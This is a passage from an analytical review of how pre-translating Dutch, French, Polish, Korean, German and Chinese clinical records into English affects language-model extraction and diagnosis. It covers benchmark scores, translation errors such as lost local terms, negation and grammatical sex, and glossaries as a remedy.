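Grading osteoarthritis depends heavily on wording, because the radiologist may describe the wear in a hip only as "minimal" or "moderate", and the model has to turn that word into a grade from 0 to 4. Phi-4's score fell by 0.078 on this task, while Mistral-Nemo's rose slightly. On prostate volume, where the model mostly copies a figure, Phi-4's score fell by 0.605.

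Subtle changes in meaning can't explain a loss that large. Each report scores between 0 and 1, so an average fall of 0.605 means that Phi-4 did worse on at least 60% of the reports, or more than 1,300 of the 2,170. The errors must also have been big, because an answer of 45 instead of 50 lowers the score by only 0.05. In many of these reports, the likely cause is that the translation left out the number or that the model failed to give a usable answer.

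Lost nuance does not easily explain the results on the sentence pairs either. The pairs are short and were originally in English, so they should have been among the easiest texts in the benchmark to translate, yet all three models fell to near chance on the translated versions. The translating model may have run the two sentences together, or begun to discuss them instead of translating them, but the paper contains no sample translations that would show whether this happened.

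Unlike Phi-4, Mistral-Nemo kept most of its scores on numbers but lost more than half of its total score on tasks with several categories. Part of that loss may come from the prompts, which the team wrote for Dutch reports. The prompt for tissue origin, for example, includes a hint that the answer usually appears at the start of the report as "aard materiaal" (nature of the material), a phrase that an English translation no longer contains. But Mistral-Nemo's score fell just as far, from 0.780 to 0.333, on classifying samples as biopsies, resections or excisions, and that prompt contains no Dutch.

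Translation probably lost some nuance as well. For instance, Phi-4's score for spotting kidney abnormalities fell from 0.905 to 0.740, which mistranslated terms could explain. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish mistranslations from other errors.

### What may have gone wrong in the procedure

Builtjes and colleagues did not measure the quality of the translations, and their supplement includes the prompts for all 28 tasks but not the translation prompt. Their software, LLM Extractinator, checks each answer against the required format and sends a faulty one back to the model, up to three times by default. If the answer is still faulty, the software fills in a random or empty placeholder and flags the case for review. The benchmark's scores do not distinguish these placeholders from other wrong answers, and the researchers did not report how often a model failed to produce a valid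 answer.

Small models fail in this way. Google's Gemma 2 2B never produced valid output, and the team left it out of the results. Translation adds another step at which a model can fail, so it may have led to more placeholders.

The translations may also have been cut short. LLM Extractinator's *Settings & Flags Reference* and an older page of its manual, *cli usage*, both give a default output limit of 512 tokens, or some 340 English words at about 1.5 tokens per word. If that limit applied to the translations, the model would not have seen the end of any longer report. The paper does not report which limit the team used, so this is only a possibility. Both manual pages advise against using the translation option.

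Two of the three models can translate medical text better than the Dutch scores suggest. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), a team at Lausanne University Hospital had six open models translate 20 French discharge letters into English, and four clinicians rated the results. They rated Llama 3.1 8B "satisfied" or better on every criterion and Phi-4 around "neutral". They found invented content in one of Llama's 20 letters and two of Phi-4's. That is not good enough for a patient's file, but it is much better than losing the key number in most reports.

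The Lausanne team ran its models uncompressed and let them write up to 8,000 tokens. One of the six, a medical adaptation of Phi-4 called Meditron3-Phi4, stopped at about 1,000 tokens because of how its developers had trained it. The clinicians were dissatisfied with its translations on every criterion and found invented content in 11 of the 20. So a length limit can ruin a model's translations even when the model it was adapted from translates tolerably. Twenty letters is a small sample, though, and the models may know French better than Dutch.

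The Nijmegen experiment shows that a hospital should not use a compressed model of this size and generation to translate its Dutch reports with this software. It is much weaker evidence about translation by a better system. The team did not try a separate translation program or translation by its own largest model, and in the Dutch brain MRI study a larger translator lost little.

### French hospital notes in 2024

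The question of whether to translate predates general-purpose chat models. Until recently, most medical text processing relied on smaller models of the BERT family, which learn each task from examples that people have labelled. English had more medical text to train on, more labelled examples and more ready-made tools. A hospital working in another language could translate its notes to use these resources, even if a model in its own language could process the originals well.

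Gérardin, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Translation on Biomedical Information Extraction*, tested whether translating into English first worked for notes from the public hospitals of Paris. The task was to find every mention of a drug, device, disorder or procedure and match it to its code in the UMLS Metathesaurus, a very large American thesaurus of medical concepts. It has at least ten times as many English terms as French ones.

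For the French route, the team trained a model on labelled French documents. For the two English routes, they translated the documents with an OPUS-MT model that they had trained further on biomedical texts. One English route then used the same kind of model as the French route, trained on labelled English hospital notes. The other used MedCAT, a ready-made English tool that does both steps at once. The team used F1 to score the codes each route assigned to a whole document.

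| Route | Hospital notes (95% interval) | Drug leaflets (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| French models on French text | 0.51 (0.47–0.55) | 0.61 (0.53–0.65) |
| Translation, then English models | 0.39 (0.34–0.44) | 0.45 (0.38–0.51) |
| Translation, then MedCAT | 0.38 (0.36–0.40) | 0.49 (0.38–0.54) |

The French route scored highest on both test sets, clearly on the hospital notes but less clearly on the leaflets, where its interval overlaps with MedCAT's. Each set held only eight documents. All the scores are low, partly because the thesaurus often has separate codes for the same concept. When a physician checked 100 errors made by the better of the two matching programs, 24 were synonyms of the right answer.

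Gérardin and colleagues blamed the translation, because the separate steps worked about as well in English as in French. Finding the terms scored 0.77 on English notes and 0.72 on French ones, and matching them to codes scored 0.74 in English and 0.57 in French. Going by those figures, the English route should have scored higher.

Their error analysis gives some support to this view. The translator rendered a French name for lupus word for word as "dispersed lupus erythematous" instead of "systemic lupus erythematosus", and wrote "crepitant" where an English doctor would write "crackles". It left the abbreviation "MFIU" (*mort fœtale in utero*, the death of a fetus in the womb) untranslated. Abbreviations were also a problem for the French route, which could find them but had no code for them in the thesaurus.

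The two routes also differed in their training data. The French model was trained on 34 labelled notes of the same kind as the eight in the test, while the English model was trained on notes by English-speaking doctors and tested on translated French ones. The scores of 0.77 and 0.74 come from notes originally written in English, so they don't show how well the English steps handle translated text. Gérardin and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch hurt the English route, which missed drug names more often. They therefore compared a French model with local examples to an English model without any, and translation can explain only part of the difference.

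### Smoking, alcohol and drugs in Dutch notes

A Dutch study from the same year was much more favourable to translation. *Extracting patient lifestyle characteristics from Dutch clinical text with BERT models* (Muizelaar, Haas and colleagues, 2024) used notes from HagaZiekenhuis, a large hospital in The Hague. For each note, a model had to classify the patient's smoking, alcohol use and drug use, choosing between current user, former user, non-user and no information.

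The team labelled 4,700 notes by hand and kept a fifth of them for testing. They translated the labelled notes with an OPUS-MT model and trained two English medical models on the translations: BioBERT, pretrained on medical research articles, and ClinicalBERT, pretrained on more than two million English clinical notes. They also trained both models on the Dutch originals, which shows how translation affected each model's results. The best Dutch model in the comparison was MedRoBERTa.nl, built from Dutch clinical notes, which the team had first trained further on all 148,768 notes it had from the hospital.

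| Model | Text | Smoking | Alcohol | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedRoBERTa.nl, further trained | Dutch | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| ClinicalBERT | Dutch | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| ClinicalBERT | English translation | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| BioBERT | Dutch | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| BioBERT | English translation | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Translation helped the English models, which had a very large language gap, in five of the six comparisons and made no difference in the sixth. The largest gain was ClinicalBERT's on smoking, from 0.25 to 0.92. A program that answered "no information" for every note would have scored about 0.20 on that task, so ClinicalBERT had learned almost nothing from the Dutch notes.

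Translating the notes and using an English model did almost as well as the Dutch model on smoking, equally well on alcohol and worse on drugs. The alcohol and drug results depend on a few notes, because the score gives each of the four answers equal weight, however rare, and the test set contained three former drinkers and one former drug user. Only the Dutch model, MedRoBERTa.nl, recognised the former drug user, which alone can add up to 0.25 to the score. On the other three drug answers, it scored very similarly to ClinicalBERT on translated text. ClinicalBERT's advantage over the other English models on alcohol also came from the former drinkers.

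Muizelaar and colleagues thought translation could give even better results. They had not had time to translate the whole collection, so they trained the English models on only the labelled notes, while the Dutch model was also trained on nearly 150,000 unlabelled ones. They also cited earlier work on German clinical text, where translating into English and using BioBERT gave the best results for assigning diagnosis codes.

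### Why the two 2024 studies disagree

The translator probably does not explain the difference in results. Both teams used OPUS-MT models, but the Paris team's model had extra training on biomedical text, while the team in The Hague used a general model that it had not adapted to medicine. The Paris team still got the worse result. Neither team tested its translator on hospital notes, though. The Paris team scored its model on abstracts of medical articles, and the only score that Muizelaar and colleagues could cite for theirs came from a general collection of sentences.

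The tasks differ more in how exact a translation they need. Records usually state in plain words whether a patient smokes, often more than once, so even an awkward translation conveys the answer. Matching a term to one of about two million codes requires wording close to the standard name, and "dispersed lupus erythematous" may not be close enough.

The training data probably matter at least as much. In The Hague the English models were trained on about 3,760 labelled notes, translated by the same translator as the test notes. If the translator always turned a Dutch phrase into the same odd English one, the model could learn what the odd phrase meant. In Paris the English tools had not been trained on any translated notes, while the French model had been trained on local ones. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the Paris team's English model on translations of the team's 34 labelled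 notes.

Like the English tools in Paris, a large language model in a zero-shot test has no labelled examples from which to learn a translator's habits. But it was trained on far more English than any BERT model, including a good deal of clumsy English, and may recognise a mention of lupus even when it is badly translated. It can also read the original French or Dutch, which ClinicalBERT could not, so it has less to gain from translation.

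## What a translation removes from a clinical text

Translation lowered almost every score on the DRAGON reports, but the scores do not show which words caused the drop. Two other studies compared the Dutch or Polish text with its English translation field by field and traced some wrong answers to the translator. In both, most of the information survived, and a few particular words caused much of the damage.

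### A Dutch term with no English equivalent

Mouheb and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on their 947 brain MRI reports, each in three forms: the original Dutch, Llama's own English translation and a translation by OPUS-MT. Medical students had filled in the correct answers by hand. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Field | Dutch report | Llama's translation | OPUS-MT's translation |
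|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage of the left inner temporal lobe | 90 | 90 | 74 |
| Fazekas grade | 94 | 94 | 78 |
| Any infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel) | 82 | 81 | 66 |
| Splinter infarcts | 66 | 37 | 55 |
| Microbleeds | 93 | 94 | 64 |
| Number of microbleeds | 80 | 81 | 57 |
| Use of measuring software | 88 | 96 | 70 |

The number of microbleeds is scored by plain accuracy. The other fields use balanced accuracy, which calculates accuracy separately for each possible answer and then averages the results, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. "Not mentioned" is one of the possible answers.

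Llama's own translation made little difference to most fields, and it significantly improved the model's detection of whether a radiologist had used measuring software. The exception was splinter infarcts, which are small, streak-like infarcts in the cerebellum. The Rotterdam radiologists call them "splinterinfarcten", a term with no equivalent in English radiology, and Llama often translated it as "small infarct". That is a reasonable translation for identifying whether the patient has had any infarct, and the score for that field barely moved. But another field was specifically for splinter infarcts, and a model cannot tell from "small infarct" that the radiologist used the special term.

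A score of 37% is little better than the 33% a program would get by always giving the same answer, because the field has three equally weighted answers (present, absent and not mentioned). With that weighting, a fall of 29 points means that the three shares of correct answers fell by 87 points in total. Only 16 of the 947 reports described a splinter infarct, while 402 stated that there were none. For the 16 positive reports to account for the whole fall, Llama would have had to recognise nearly all of them in Dutch and almost none in English. More likely, many of the lost points came from the 402 negative reports, where "no splinter infarcts" had become "no small infarcts" and the model answered "not mentioned".

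The team then told Llama to translate the term as "splinter infarct", and the score went back up to 65%. The other fields changed little, though accuracy fell from 81% to 77% on the number of microbleeds and from 75% to 70% on the number of lacunes (small, deep infarcts). "Splinter infarct" would puzzle many English-speaking radiologists, but it works here because the extraction prompt uses the same phrase, so the model can match the two.

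OPUS-MT was a much worse translator than Llama. Kaouther Mouheb, the paper's first author, rated the translations of 50 reports and found 94% of Llama's good, against 26% of OPUS-MT's. One person's ratings are limited evidence, but the extraction scores support them. Llama did significantly better on the Dutch originals than on OPUS-MT's translations for 13 fields, about half of those compared. On splinter infarcts, however, OPUS-MT's translations did better than Llama's, possibly because a cruder translator is more likely to translate word for word.

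### The patient's sex in Polish records

In *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights*, Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues (2025) used the medical summaries of 1,679 children with allergic diseases, written by three doctors at a Polish rehabilitation hospital. They had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, extract each child's age, sex, drugs and skin lesions, first from the Polish text and then from an English translation made by a language model. They checked 70 translations per doctor by hand and judged their quality very high.

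| Field | Llama 3 8B, Polish → English | Gemma 7B, Polish → English |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.92 |
| Drug names | 0.858 → 0.887 | 0.609 → 0.740 |
| Skin lesions | no clear trend | no clear trend |
| Age | worse for one doctor, better for another | worse for one doctor, better for another |

Polish nouns, past-tense verbs and adjectives change their endings with the sex of the person. A doctor who writes "pacjentka" (patient), "była" (was) and "przyjęta" (admitted) has marked the patient as female three times. For a male patient, the words are "pacjent", "był" and "przyjęty". Both versions translate into English as "patient", "was" and "admitted".

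Accuracy on sex fell by only a few points for both models and all three doctors, probably because many translations still contained a "he" or a "she". The models also sometimes guessed. In one answer, the model noted that the text did not mention the patient's gender and chose female as "the common gender for a 13-year-old". A guess is right about half the time, so the sex may have been lost from roughly twice as many records as the fall in accuracy suggests.

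Losing the Polish word endings in translation made the patient's sex harder to identify, but it also made drug names easier to find. Polish changes the ending of a drug name depending on its role in the sentence, and a model may not recognise the altered form. English doesn't change the name.

The ages went wrong because doctors write them in a format that hardly anyone uses outside medicine, in which "5 4/12" means five years and four months. On the summaries of the doctor who wrote the longest texts, both models got the age exactly right more often after translation, but the average error also grew, from 0.216 to 3.367 years for Llama. Tworek and colleagues conclude that wrong ages became rarer but much further off. They also report that the difference mostly disappeared when they rounded ages to whole years. Rounding should not remove an average error of more than three years, so the 3.367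 figure is doubtful, and a few badly garbled ages may have produced it.

### Other kinds of loss

*Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Heidelberg University Hospital in which DeepL, a commercial service, translated 310 German radiology reports into English. Eight radiologists compared the translations with the originals and corrected the translations. Examples from this and the other studies cover most of the ways a clinical text loses information in translation.

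| Kind of loss | Original | English version | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local term | "splinterinfarcten" | "small infarct" | Mouheb and colleagues |
| Technical term that resembles another | "Mehrsklerosierung" (increased hardening, for instance of bone) | "multiple sclerosis" | Seibold and colleagues |
| Anatomy | a joint within a finger or toe | the joint at the base of a toe | Seibold and colleagues |
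| Side of the body | worse on the left | worse on the right | Mouheb and colleagues |
| Abbreviation | "MFIU" (death of a fetus in the womb) | "MFIU" | Gérardin and colleagues |
| Grammatical information | "pacjentka" (female patient) | "patient" | Tworek and colleagues |
| Negation | no lesions that take up contrast agent | no "adjacent" lesions | Mouheb and colleagues |
| Numbers and dates | ages such as "5 4/12" | some ages wrong by years | Tworek and colleagues |
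| Omitted text | number of microbleeds | often no usable number | Mouheb and colleagues |

In the negation example, the translator kept the word "no", but the English sentence no longer rules out what the radiologist ruled out. The same thing happens when "no splinter infarcts" becomes "no small infarcts". This matters a lot in radiology because so much of a report lists things the radiologist looked for and did not find. An extraction system has to distinguish "the radiologist checked and there was none" from "the radiologist did not mention it", and Llama already confused these two answers more than any others when it read the Dutch.

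The figures for OPUS-MT show how much a translator can lose by leaving text out or making it unrecognisable. Each test set contained about 470 reports, and the medical students had recorded a number of microbleeds (often zero) for about 265 of them. Llama gave a number for 174 of these 265 reports when it read the Dutch, 180 when it read its own translation, and only 68 when it read OPUS-MT's. The numbers it found in OPUS-MT's translations were nearly all correct, and the missing ones account for almost all the errors on that field. Mouheb and colleagues say that OPUS-MT often left its translations incomplete and mistranslated medical terms, but they do not say how much each problem contributed.

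Seibold and colleagues also compared the errors of several other translation systems on 30 of the reports. The systems repeatedly made errors in abbreviations, terminology, anatomy and diagnoses. They also made errors about the side of the body, negation and recommended follow-up, but less often. A hospital may worry more about these rarer errors, because a report that names the wrong side can look normal.

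### Why the model cannot correct the translator

In pre-translation, the model that does the task never sees the original, so by the data processing inequality it cannot recover information that the translation drops. For example, Polish summaries for a girl and a boy might both become "The patient was admitted with asthma". No model, including the one that translated them, could tell from the English alone which summary describes the girl.

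A fluent mistake is also hard to notice. A model may or may not interpret the German word "Mehrsklerosierung" correctly, but if the translation turns it into "multiple sclerosis", the error looks plausible because radiologists write about multiple sclerosis all the time. The model may then copy the wrong disease into the patient's data.

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, traced one such mistake. They had a small model based on Mistral 7B translate 200 Korean psychiatric interview notes into English and then list five clues to the diagnosis for each. In one note it translated "mother" as "grandmother", then listed "grandmother" among the clues. They counted this clue as a hallucination because the Korean note mentions no grandmother, but it matched the translation the model had been given. Such a mistake could matter in psychiatry,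 because a mother's illness is a stronger sign of a patient's own risk than a grandmother's is.

Even so, translation helped this model. Kim and colleagues found 2.12 translation errors per 250 words and judged that none would change the diagnosis. When the model read the Korean notes directly, 30.2% of its clues contained something that was not in the note, compared with 13.4% when it read the English. It also named the right diagnosis first in 74.5% of cases when reading English, compared with 59% when reading Korean. Diagnoses were not significantly worse for notes with more translation errors. The model evidently misread Korean far more often than it made translation errors that affected its choice between four diagnoses.

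A simple formula shows when the trade is worth making. Let p be the probability that the translation keeps the fact a field depends on. Let e be the probability that the model reads the fact correctly in English, and o the probability that it reads it correctly in the original language. Leaving lucky guesses aside, translating improves the field when

p × e > o

For example, if a model reads a field correctly 95% of the time in English and 90% of the time in Dutch, translation helps only if it keeps the fact in more than 90 / 95 = 94.7% of reports. This comparison has to be made separately for each field. In the Polish records, the result was different for drug names and for sex, although the models and the translations were the same.

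*MedErrBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if a clinical case contains a mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis or laboratory value, and then locate and correct it. When the researchers machine-translated the Chinese cases into English, most models did worse on all three tasks, though the size of the drop varied. Such a test depends on every detail of the text, so a translator could easily interfere with it, either by introducing a new mistake or by correcting the one the model is supposed to find.

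### What a better translator or a glossary can repair

A better translator can avoid many of these losses, because English has ways to say that the left side was worse, that a child is five years and four months old, or that a bone shows increased sclerosis. Replacing OPUS-MT with Llama recovered nearly everything that OPUS-MT had lost in the Dutch reports.

Abbreviations are a harder problem because their meaning often depends on the hospital or department. *MultiGraSCCo* (2026) is a set of clinical documents translated from German into several languages. Before translation, GPT-4.1 wrote out every marked abbreviation in full, including units and titles, and corrected the marked typing errors. This lets the translator work from whole words, but the abbreviations and errors must first be identified, and the model may expand an abbreviation incorrectly.

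For local terms, a translator needs a glossary that lists each term with the translation to use. The instruction about splinter infarcts was a one-entry glossary. Mouheb and colleagues point out that this approach requires knowing the local terms in advance. They found theirs because they had hand-labelled answers for every report and could see one score drop sharply. A hospital that translates without checking any fields would not see such a drop.

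Tests of translation systems support using glossaries in general. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (2025), which compares the entries to a yearly competition, reports that giving systems the right terms consistently improved both the overall translation and the accuracy of the terms. Long financial documents remained difficult.

But a model does not always use the translations in its glossary. In *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025), which describes an entry to the same competition, two small models of about four billion parameters used the required translation for only about 40% to 55% of the specialised terms, which are the words a glossary is for. When the glossary contained words picked at random from the text, they used the required translation 77% to 96% of the time, because most of those were everyday words. A larger model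 may do much better, as Llama 70B did with "splinter infarct". Whatever the model's size, a program can check whether the required term appears in the output.

Choosing the entries also takes local knowledge. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) covers translation into Swedish and lists 33 Swedish clinical expressions that models tend to replace with word-for-word versions of the English. One is "resistens", which in a Swedish examination note can mean a lump that the doctor can feel. Translating it into English as "resistance" would lose the finding. The team also used a Swedish medical vocabulary of more than 60,000 entries, but still needed the short list because a vocabulary of standard terms does not necessarily include the wording doctors use in practice.

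A translation can lose information even when it is correct by ordinary standards. "Patient" is the correct English for the Polish "pacjentka", but it omits the patient's sex unless the translator adds a word and writes "female patient". This is probably why the Polish team could rate its translations very highly and still find the sex missing from some of them. A prompt can ask the translator to include it, provided that someone has noticed the problem. A hospital can also extract the sex from the original text. Tworek and colleagues wrote simple rules that check the word endings in the first six words of the Polish summary, and these found the child's sex in more than 98% of cases, slightly better than either language model.

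Kim and colleagues give the example of "hwabyung", a Korean term for a condition in which a person suppresses intense anger at an injustice and develops symptoms such as a tight chest or a feeling of heat rising from the gut. Western diagnostic systems have no direct equivalent. "Anger disorder" or "depression" would each leave out part of the meaning, so a translator would have to keep the Korean word and add a sentence of explanation, which helps only if the model can use the explanation.

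Solved examples may help more than a glossary when the model already reads the language. Mouheb and colleagues added three solved Dutch reports to the prompt, choosing those that shared the most words with the new report, and the score for splinter infarcts rose from 66% to 86%. The glossary had only brought the translated reports back to about the level of the Dutch reports without solved examples. They did not try solved examples with the translated reports, which might have improved as much.

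### How good medical translation is now

The Heidelberg study is the most detailed recent measurement for a pair of well-resourced languages. DeepL translated the reports in January 2026, without a glossary or any preparation of the text. The eight radiologists gave 520 ratings on a five-point scale, with an average of 3.73. They rated 65.2% of the translations good or excellent and 11.2% poor or unusable.

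The readers hardly agreed on these ratings. For the 30 reports that all eight of them rated, agreement was 0.078 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. At least one reader rated the translation poor or unusable for 18 of the 30, which sounds alarming. But suppose that every reader gave a poor rating 11.2% of the time, regardless of the report. The share of reports with at least one poor rating would then be

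1 − (1 − 0.112)⁸ = 0.61

which is almost exactly the 18 out of 30 that the study found. The 18 reports may therefore be not much worse than the other 12. The readers agreed far better about which words to change, so their corrections are more informative than their ratings.

None of the study's automatic checks, including two that asked Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.1 to judge the translation, could reliably pick out the 18 reports, partly because the readers' ratings were so noisy. When Seibold and colleagues counted only the eight reports that at least two readers had rated poor, the two language models did moderately well. Given one report from that group and one from outside it, they would rank the two correctly about 78% of the time. A hospital could use such a check to decide which translations a person should read first, but not to approve the rest.

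Seibold and colleagues also scored 51 translation systems by how closely their output matched the corrected DeepL translations. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 61.5, while the radiologists' corrected versions scored 85.8 when compared with one another. Because the reference texts began as DeepL translations, a system that worded a sentence differently lost points even if its version was equally good. The scores therefore do not show that GPT-5.1 translates worse than a radiologist, or even worse than DeepL.

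Small models that a hospital can run itself vary more. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, clinicians found no invented content in the English translations of 20 French discharge letters by Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, but they found some in the translations by each of the other five models tested. Twenty letters are too few to show that Mistral Small is safe, since a model that invented something in 10% of letters would still have about a 12% chance of translating 20 letters without inventing anything.

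Several studies measure translation out of English, usually for patients. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, translators found five potentially harmful errors in translations by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate and none in ChatGPT-4's. They considered mistranslated or unexplained acronyms harmful. In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested translations of a plain summary for a patient and a letter between doctors full of jargon and abbreviations. Chinese translations of the letter matched a professional translation much less closely than those of the summary. For one model, Gemma 2, the score for shared wording fell from 0.52 to 0.25. The Vietnamese scores fell only slightly, and some of the Arabic ones rose. The study used only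 two documents, both invented, so it cannot separate the effect of jargon from other differences between them.

Better evidence on specialised vocabulary comes from an unusual source. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Specialists marked every error as minor, major or critical and calculated a score for each passage:

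score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / number of words

One critical error in a 214-word passage lowers its score by nearly 12 points. The models averaged 95.2 on a theoretical work that already had two English translations and 79.9 on a book of drug recipes that had never been translated into English. Most of the difference came from two recipe passages packed with rare terms, where the translations failed badly. The other recipe passages scored within four points of the theoretical work. Passages with rarer terms scored lower, with a correlation of −0.97, though the two failed passages probably account for much of that.

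The models could evidently translate Greek prose that they had probably never seen in English, but they struggled with its vocabulary. The term "splinterinfarcten" caused similar trouble in otherwise good translations from Dutch, which has vastly more training text than Greek. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest using the rarity of terms to flag passages likely to contain critical errors. A hospital could similarly list the words in its records that seldom occur in other text and check how the translator handles them.

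## Diagnosis and medical examination questions

To suggest a diagnosis, a model has to combine several clues in the text with medical knowledge from its training, whereas to extract the size of a tumour it only has to find a number and copy it. The translator may lose a clue. Even a translation that loses nothing can affect the diagnosis, because the model may recall facts about a disease better in one language than in another.

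A diagnosis may survive translation errors better than a single extracted fact does, because clues overlap. If the translator garbles a patient's fever, the cough and the X-ray may still point to pneumonia. On Korean psychiatric notes, the small model that Kim and colleagues tested diagnosed patients more accurately from its own English version, despite some translation errors. But a study of ten models on Chinese hospital cases found the opposite.

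### Ten models on Chinese case histories

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents RadM-Bench, a set of 720 radiology cases. Half are English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public collection of the European Society of Radiology. The other half are routine cases from a teaching hospital in China, with histories in Chinese. OpenAI's and Google's commercial models did worse on the Chinese half. Given the history and a few key images, o3 scored 1.14 out of 3 on the English cases and 0.79 on the Chinese ones. InternVL3-78B, from the Shanghai AI Lab, did better on the Chinese cases, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.48 on the English ones.

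Language was one possible reason, so the team had DeepSeek-V3 translate all 360 Chinese histories into English and tested the ten models again, using the history without the images. Each model listed five possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. Two radiologists gave a diagnosis 1 point if it named the right kind of disease, 2 if it added either the organ or the cause, and 3 if it added both. The five places on the list carry weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the best product is the score for the case:

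score = max (weight × points)

A complete diagnosis in third place therefore earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, slightly less than a partial one in first place.

All ten models scored lower on the English histories, nine of them significantly. Wu and colleagues give the size of the change for six.

| Model | Developer | Change after translation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | −0.19 | < 0.001 |
| MedGemma-4B | Google | −0.19 | < 0.001 |
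| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Alibaba | −0.18 | < 0.001 |
| InternVL3-78B | Shanghai AI Lab | −0.16 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | −0.03 | 0.38 |

o3's score fell from 0.59 to 0.40. Over 360 cases, that is about 68 points, equivalent to losing a complete first-place diagnosis in 23 cases or a disease name alone in 68. The radiologists did not know which model had written an answer, but they could see the language of the history on their screen.

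Wu and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the translation lost information, because technical terms, idioms and contextual cues can be weakened or changed in English. The fall in o3's score supports this explanation, since a model trained mostly on English should have done better with English input if the translation had lost nothing. But they give no examples of lost details and don't measure translation quality. They also warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because translating a history can change its content.

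Even so, they conclude that the experiment rules out a penalty for Chinese input, which does not follow. For o3, the net effect of −0.19 could mean no penalty and a translation loss of 0.19, or equally a penalty of 0.10 and a loss of 0.29. The experiment shows only that the translation loss was larger than the penalty.

Llama 4 Scout may well have been weaker in Chinese than in English. All ten models read the same translations, so a model that is weaker in Chinese should show a smaller fall, and Llama's was the smallest. This fits a study of rare diseases, *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, in which two Llama 3.1 models were less accurate in Chinese than in English, while two Qwen2.5 models were about equally accurate in both.

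MedGemma's result is harder to explain by lost information. It scored about 0.44 on the Chinese cases with images, and images had raised every model's score by at least 23%, so its score on the Chinese histories alone can't have been much above 0.36. That score must have fallen by at least half after translation, whereas o3's fell by about a third with the same translations. MedGemma is a very small model, and something other than the missing details may have lowered its score. Wu and colleagues say they used the same prompt template in both conditions, which could mean that the English histories came with Chinese instructions.

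### An examination translated by specialists

If a machine translator's mistakes caused the fall, a careful human translation should prevent it. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such a translation on 562 practice questions for China's qualifying examination for attending physicians in radiation oncology. A senior specialist with 15 years of experience translated the questions for their clinical meaning rather than word for word, and a second specialist checked the result. In November 2025, the team tested four models on the Chinese and English versions through the models' public websites, with web search turned off.

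| Model | Chinese | English | Change (points) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | 86.3% | 83.3% | −3.0 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.2% | 80.8% | −4.5 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.6% | 82.2% | −0.4 | 0.923 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 76.2% | +1.1 | 0.655 |

DeepSeek's drop of 25 questions out of 562 is the only statistically significant change, and it is borderline. The P values in this comparison appear to be uncorrected, and the correction for multiple comparisons that the team applied elsewhere would raise DeepSeek's to 0.052. Each model answered each question only once, so part of every change could be ordinary variation between runs.

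If translating lowered scores only through translation errors, all four models should have done about as well on this English version as on the Chinese. Gemini and GPT-5 did, but the two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, scored slightly lower. If those small falls are real, they suggest that some of the Chinese models' medical knowledge is tied to the Chinese language. Both models presumably learned Chinese treatment guidelines from Chinese documents, and may retrieve them less reliably when the question is in English. In that case, a hospital could lose accuracy by translating even if the translation were perfect.

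Memorisation could produce the same pattern. The questions are public practice material, and a model trained on them would recognise the Chinese wording but not a new English version. Zhou and colleagues searched online for matching text and found none, and no model repeated the official explanations word for word. They say they can't rule out memorisation, because the developers do not publish their training data.

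English did not help GPT-5 either, although it had the lowest score in Chinese. The team looked for the reason in the 140 Chinese questions that GPT-5 got wrong. For 64 of these, it had given no explanation or an ambiguous one. The specialists sorted the other 76:

- in 33, GPT-5 followed international guidelines where the answer key follows Chinese ones;
- in 16, it used Western statistics, for example that head and neck tumours make up less than 5% of cancers, when the Chinese figure is 5% to 10%;
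- in 27, it made an error of fact or logic.

Of the 76 classified errors, 49 (64.5%) came from a mismatch between international and Chinese sources. These make up 35% of all 140 errors, but nobody knows how many of the 64 unclassified errors had the same cause. Some of the 49 are also debatable. For one patient who had had surgery for a testicular tumour, GPT-5 recommended a radiation dose of 40–45 gray, while the answer key gives 20–30. The specialists counted this as a difference between guidelines, but they traced the higher dose to protocols for high-risk or relapsed disease, so GPT-5 may have misjudged the patient's condition.

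Other results from the same test also point to missing local knowledge. GPT-5 correctly answered 81.0% of the questions that required reasoning about a patient and 71.4% of those that required recalling a fact. Translation can't fix this, because the question doesn't include the Chinese guideline in either language.

Translating a case from Dutch or Chinese into English can remove a useful cue about which country's guidelines apply. This test would probably not have detected such a loss, because the prompt instructed the models to follow Chinese practice.

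### Older and smaller models gained more

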